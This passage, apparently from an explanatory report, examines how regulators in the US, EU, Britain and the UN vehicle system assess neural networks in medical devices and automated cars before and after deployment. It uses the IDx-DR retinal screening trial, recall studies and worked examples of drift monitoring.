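A figure such as 0.0038 can look more certain than it is. If laser-treated patients made up 2% of the people screened instead of 1%, and those with clear photographs made up 89%, the total would be about 0.0058. The confidence limits of 219 and 199 don't allow for such an error, because they were calculated as if the number of sick patients in each group were known.

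The health service should therefore give a range and show how the result changes with each doubtful assumption. Leaving the numbers out would be worse, because the service could then say only that the network does less well on some patients, and it might have spent its money on improving the clear photographs. The calculation shows that the laser scars matter most, and this would still be true if the 0.2 were really 0.15 or 0.25.

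Nobody has good evidence of how much safety cases reduce accidents. Industries that use them often also have strict regulators and experienced engineers, so a good safety record doesn't show which of these was responsible. Serious accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. There is even less evidence on this point for AMLAS, since Laher and colleagues recorded what two companies thought of the method, not what happened to patients.

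Researchers could measure part of the benefit of a safety case without waiting for accidents. They could plant faults in the evidence for several networks, such as patients who appear in both the training and test data. Half of the reviewers would get a full safety case, and the other half only the ordinary test reports. If the reviewers with safety cases found no more of the faults than the others did, the extra work would be hard to justify.

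## What do regulators require before and after deployment?

Regulators differ in how much evidence they want before a neural network goes into use, and in who checks that evidence. In the United States, a company usually needs permission to sell a diagnostic network, but it can often get this by showing that the network resembles a product already on sale. An American carmaker can release an automated driving system without any federal agency testing how well it drives. European and British law requires more checks before such a car goes on the road. After release, regulators in all these places rely heavily on companies to report problems, and a missed diagnosis may take a year or more to come to light.

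### Similarity or new evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. The most common route to market is 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

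If a new device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, supported by evidence about the device itself. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all AI-enabled devices have taken the 510(k) route. That route doesn't require a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients and test the device on them instead of on old records.

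Comparing a device with a predicate lets manufacturers avoid repeating trials for small changes, but small differences can add up. Suppose the FDA accepted a network whose sensitivity was two percentage points below its predicate's, and the next manufacturer used that network as its own predicate. After five such steps, sensitivity could be ten points lower than in the original trial.

The retinal system IDx-DR took the De Novo route. It examines photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and tells the clinic whether to refer the patient, without a doctor reading the pictures. The FDA authorised it on 11 April 2018, 89 days after receiving the request. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff founded the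 company that makes IDx-DR.

### What the IDx-DR trial tested

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and OCT scans of the same eyes. A specialist reading centre graded these without seeing the network's results.

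IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it. The researchers had deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes, to get enough serious cases. After correcting for this, they estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% they had discussed with the FDA beforehand. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below 85%.

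An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, missing about three of every 100 cases. In the clinics, the network missed about 13 of every 100. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that sensitivity was lower in the clinics because the reading centre could see signs of disease outside the network's pictures, the clinic staff's photographs were worse than a professional's, and the trial was less selective about its patients.

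These figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The reading centre couldn't grade 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of the other 33. If the network had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Ten of the 33 had the disease, and counting them as missed would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. Under IDx-DR's instructions, clinics should retest or refer patients with rejected photographs at once, so whether these patients get care depends on the clinic.

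The network identified all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but by the zero-failure rule it could still miss up to 17% of such cases.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to one model of camera and to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The label also warns that the system doesn't check for other eye diseases. A patient may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy, but in the trial IDx-DR didn't refer six of the eleven people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

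The decision also set conditions for every later device of the same type. Manufacturers must test under realistic conditions of use, measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, and give a confidence interval for each figure. They must also justify treating several pictures of one patient as independent trials.

IDx-DR could now serve as a predicate. One later submission for the same kind of system contained no new clinical data. Innolitics lists software checks and a usability study of a changed user interface, and refers to the 2018 trial for the rest. When the company adapted its system to a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which the researchers designed with FDA input. It is sensible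 that only the camera change led to a new clinical study, since it changed the network's input while the interface change did not.

### Approving updates in advance

A developer may want to retrain a network several times a year, and filing a new application for each version would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review specified updates before the developer makes them. The agency published its first final guidance on such plans in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and how they could affect safety. All three routes to market allow such plans.

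For example, the developer of a retinal network might plan to add support for a second camera model. The plan could require the updated network to detect the disease in at least 175 of 200 new patients who have it, and to perform no worse than before on images from the first camera. If the updated network passes, the developer can release it without another application. A version that also detected glaucoma would need a new application because the plan doesn't cover that change.

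A weak plan can allow bad updates. If the updated network's true sensitivity is only 85%, it has about a 19% chance of finding at least 175 of the 200. If the developer tried five versions like this, each on a new group of patients, the chance that at least one passed would be about 65%, so the plan should limit the number of attempts. It should also compare each update with the version that the FDA reviewed, because comparing only with the previous update would allow the same gradual decline as a chain of predicates.

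Guidance on the rest of a network's life is less settled. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft that covers risks, data and the user interface throughout the product's life, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Under the draft, developers should also watch for drift, a gradual change in a network's inputs or performance, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The FDA gave the final version a low priority for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The guidance was still a draft in late 2026, and even final FDA guidance only gives recommendations.

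### Advice that the FDA doesn't review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts medical software from FDA regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

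Networks that read mammograms or retinal photographs fail the first condition. A tool like Penda's AI Consult reads text, so it might pass that condition in the United States. The fourth condition is harder for a language model to meet, because the reason it gives for its advice may not be the real one. A doctor can still compare the advice with the patient's record and a treatment guideline, but that takes time and may not reveal what the model overlooked.

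The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. The agency now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only that one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the FDA didn't define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Doctors often disagree about what is appropriate, as the physicians who rated visits in Kenya did.

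Whether software is regulated also depends on its purpose. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a program that estimates long-term heart risk from blood pressure, smoking and laboratory results can be exempt, but one that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device. The stricter rules therefore apply when a doctor has the least time to check the answer.

The agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. A day later it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (JD Supra, 2026) reports.

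For devices built on generative AI, which includes language models, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. It suggests judging a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also proposes a competency assessment, loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no requirements.

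### What recalls show

If premarket testing is too weak, some of the faults it misses should show up later as recalls. A recall can mean correcting a product, for example with new software, or removing it from use. Lee and colleagues matched the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by November 2024 to the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors.

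Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may contribute, but they haven't tested this.

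The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm these numbers. Lee and colleagues also counted each recall of the same device separately, so a few devices have a large effect on the numbers. In their survival analysis, which follows each device to its first recall, 96.6% of devices had no recall in the first year.

A newer study gives a weaker result. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had recalls:

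| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were recalled at three times the rate of devices with one. But after adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around these figures overlap almost completely. Devices with no information on a study had 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Hardware was a much stronger predictor, and some of those recalls may have had nothing to do with a neural network.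 The two recall studies cover mostly the same devices, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

A recall means that a company or regulator found a problem serious enough to act on, so the number of recalls doesn't measure how often devices fail. A network that misses 10% of tumours will not be recalled if hospitals never check its results, while a better one may be recalled several times because its maker audits it carefully. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either of the two safety databases they searched, so those databases would have given no warning about them.

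### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires an outside check of most diagnostic software before sale. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, examines the manufacturer's clinical evidence and quality system. The manufacturer then has to monitor the device in use.

The EU's AI Act adds duties. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if medical-device law already requires an outside check of it. The manufacturer must manage risks, show that its training data are suitable, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and state how accurate the system is. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for the two laws, and the notified body can check compliance with both together. The Act also lets the manufacturer define later changes at the first assessment, much like an American change control plan does.

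These duties don't apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 moved their start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For separately listed uses, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on sale by the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its maker later changes the design significantly. The rules for medical devices may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move these devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties wouldn't apply directly.

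Hospitals will also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for cancer screening, because some missed cancers appear up to two years after a clear result.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up the AI Airlock programme to find out which rules would work. Since 2024, small groups of developers have worked with the regulator and the NHS on problems that existing rules don't handle well, such as testing a language model for invented content or detecting drift in a model used in a hospital. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. Since June 2025, British rules have required manufacturers of all medical devices to plan how they will monitor their products and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

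### Cars and aircraft

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for parts such as brakes and airbags. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, though some states require permits for driverless cars. The NHTSA can investigate after release and force a recall if it can show a safety defect. Its investigation of how Tesla's driving system warns drivers in poor visibility was still open after two years, and drivers were still using the system.

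Since 2021, the NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was active in the 30 seconds before impact. Much of the data on Waymo comes from these reports. But the requirement doesn't cover near misses, and it wouldn't have brought Waymo's school-bus violations to the agency's attention.

Under the United Nations agreement that Europe, Japan and many other countries follow, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. The manufacturer must show an authority that the system avoids the collisions a competent and careful driver would avoid. If the driver does not respond to a prompt to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car, whereas Uber's operator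 in Tempe had 0.2 seconds to respond. In 2026 the UN's vehicle forum took up a much broader regulation on automated driving, which requires a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in use.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that authorised vehicles must meet. The principles must ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the car is driving itself. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and the government can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second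 half of 2027, with small passenger services starting earlier.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed rules for machine learning in November 2025. They cover systems that assist a human or work alongside one, but not systems that act on their own. Developers would have to define the conditions of use, show that the data cover those conditions, and document training and testing as carefully as aviation software engineers document code. These requirements suit networks that stop learning before they enter service, such as those built for ACAS Xu.

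### What the technical standards cover

Regulators write fairly general rules, and engineers use technical standards to work out the details. Four of them deal with different sources of danger in a car:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A camera's circuit fails |
| ISO 21448 | Danger when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough | The software keeps changing its classification of a woman with a bicycle |
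| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data, training and testing | The training pictures include too few people pushing bicycles |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle with no human driver | The company hasn't considered people who cross away from a crosswalk |

ISO 26262 grades hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could avoid it. For the highest grade, it recommends that random hardware faults defeat a safety function less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of the parts, but that method doesn't work for a neural network's errors, which don't come from parts wearing out. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply an equivalent number for these errors.

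UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate either. It lists what a safety case has to address, but the company justifies its own targets and an independent assessor checks the argument. American law doesn't require companies to follow any of the four standards. A car could fully meet ISO 26262 and still hit a pedestrian because its neural network misclassified her, since the standard doesn't count that error as a fault.

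### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals and manufacturers have to record enough to reconstruct later how an error happened. For each patient, a screening service should log the software version, the camera, the image quality, the network's score and the decision that followed. The score is more useful than the network's answer alone, because the service can use it to work out how a different threshold would have changed that answer. The service also needs to link the log to the patient's later diagnosis.

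These diagnoses arrive at different times. Suppose a service photographs 1,000 people a week, 40 of whom have serious eye disease. The network refers 38 of the 40, along with 62 healthy people. Specialists examine these 100 within a few weeks, so the service soon learns that 38% of the referrals were right. But nobody examines the 900 people the network cleared, and the two of them who are sick may not get a diagnosis until their next screening a year later. The service can't estimate sensitivity before then unless specialists reread a sample of the photographs the network cleared.

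Suppose a change in the camera's software halves the network's sensitivity. The network then finds 19 sick people a week instead of 38, and the referral rate falls from 10% to 8.1%. Chance alone moves the weekly rate by about one percentage point, so one low week is weak evidence of a fault. The service might investigate only when the rate fell below 7.2%, which would happen by chance about once in 14 years. It would then take about seven weeks on average to notice the problem.

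A cumulative sum chart is faster because it combines evidence from several weeks. Each week, the service subtracts that week's referral rate from 10%, takes off an allowance of one point, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + 10 − rate − 1).

At 8.1%, the total rises by 0.9 a week. If the service investigates when the total passes 2.5, it will usually notice the problem in the third or fourth week. Under the same assumptions, a false alarm would occur about once in 26 years.

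Real referral rates also change for harmless reasons, such as a clinic opening in a younger area, so false alarms would be more common. The chart would also miss a fault that made the network refer 19 fewer sick people and 19 more healthy ones, because the referral rate would stay at 10%. The specialists' results would reveal this fault, because only 19% of the referrals would be right instead of 38%. The service should therefore track both the referral rate and the share of referrals that are right, separately for each camera and clinic.

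The service also has to decide beforehand when to stop using the network. At half its normal sensitivity, the network misses 21 of 40 sick people a week, while trained graders who miss 10% would miss four. The service should switch back to the graders as soon as it has good evidence of such a drop, even if nobody knows the cause. If the fault affects only one camera model, the service can stop using the network for that model only. Going back to the previous version of the network helps if an update caused the fault, but not if the camera changed, because the old version would receive the same altered pictures.

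If the fault lasted three weeks, the service would miss 57 more patients than usual. It would need good logs to identify the roughly 2,750 people cleared in that time, have graders reread their photographs, and call back the patients it had missed.

### Who has to prove what

| System of rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices, 510(k) | The maker shows the FDA that its device is equivalent to an older one | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
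| US medical devices, De Novo | The maker gives the FDA evidence about the new device | The same, plus any conditions set for that type of device |
| EU medical devices | The maker satisfies a notified body, in future under the AI Act too | The maker monitors the device, and hospitals will have to oversee it and keep logs |
| US road vehicles | The maker certifies that it meets the standards for vehicle parts | The maker reports crashes, and the regulator has to show a defect to force a recall |
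| UN Regulation 157 | The maker satisfies a national authority | The authority can withdraw its approval |
| British automated vehicles | The company shows that the vehicle drives safely and legally | The company stays responsible, and the government can withdraw authorisation |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. If nobody yet knows whether a driving system is safe in fog, the American rules let it stay on the road until the regulator can show a defect. Under the British Act, the company has to show that the system is safe enough before it goes into use.

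### Too slow or too lenient?

Regulatory delay can harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would gain from lighter rules, but eye screening supports its point. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. If 1,000 people with retinopathy get no examination and a network could find 870 of them, delaying the network by a year leaves those 870 undiagnosed for that year.

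The FDA's review of IDx-DR took less than three months. The trial before it was the larger burden, and it showed that the network missed four times as many cases in clinics as in the laboratory. If regulators didn't require such trials, products would reach patients sooner, but doctors would know less about how many cases those products miss.

The opposite complaint is that the rules allow devices onto the market with too little testing. Of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 398 had no clinical performance study or no information about one. Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the earlier recall study, said regulators should either require proper human studies first or grant approvals that expire unless the evidence shows the device works (Johns Hopkins news release, quoted in Optometry Times, 2025).

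An approval that expires could reduce both problems. Suppose a retinal network has a true sensitivity of 90%, and its maker has two years to show that the sensitivity is above 85%. A study with about 280 diseased patients would have an 80% chance of showing this. If one patient in ten has the disease, specialists would need to examine about 2,800 people, which is feasible for a product that many clinics use. But patients would bear the risk in the meantime, and a regulator might hesitate to let the approval lapse once clinics depended on the network.

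The FDA is asking whether to make a similar exchange for generative AI, accepting more uncertainty before release and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This is reasonable where errors show up quickly and a doctor can correct them, as in drafting a routine letter. It is much harder to justify for a network used to decide who needs to see a specialist, because the patients it wrongly clears are the last to be diagnosed, so monitoring finds those errors late.
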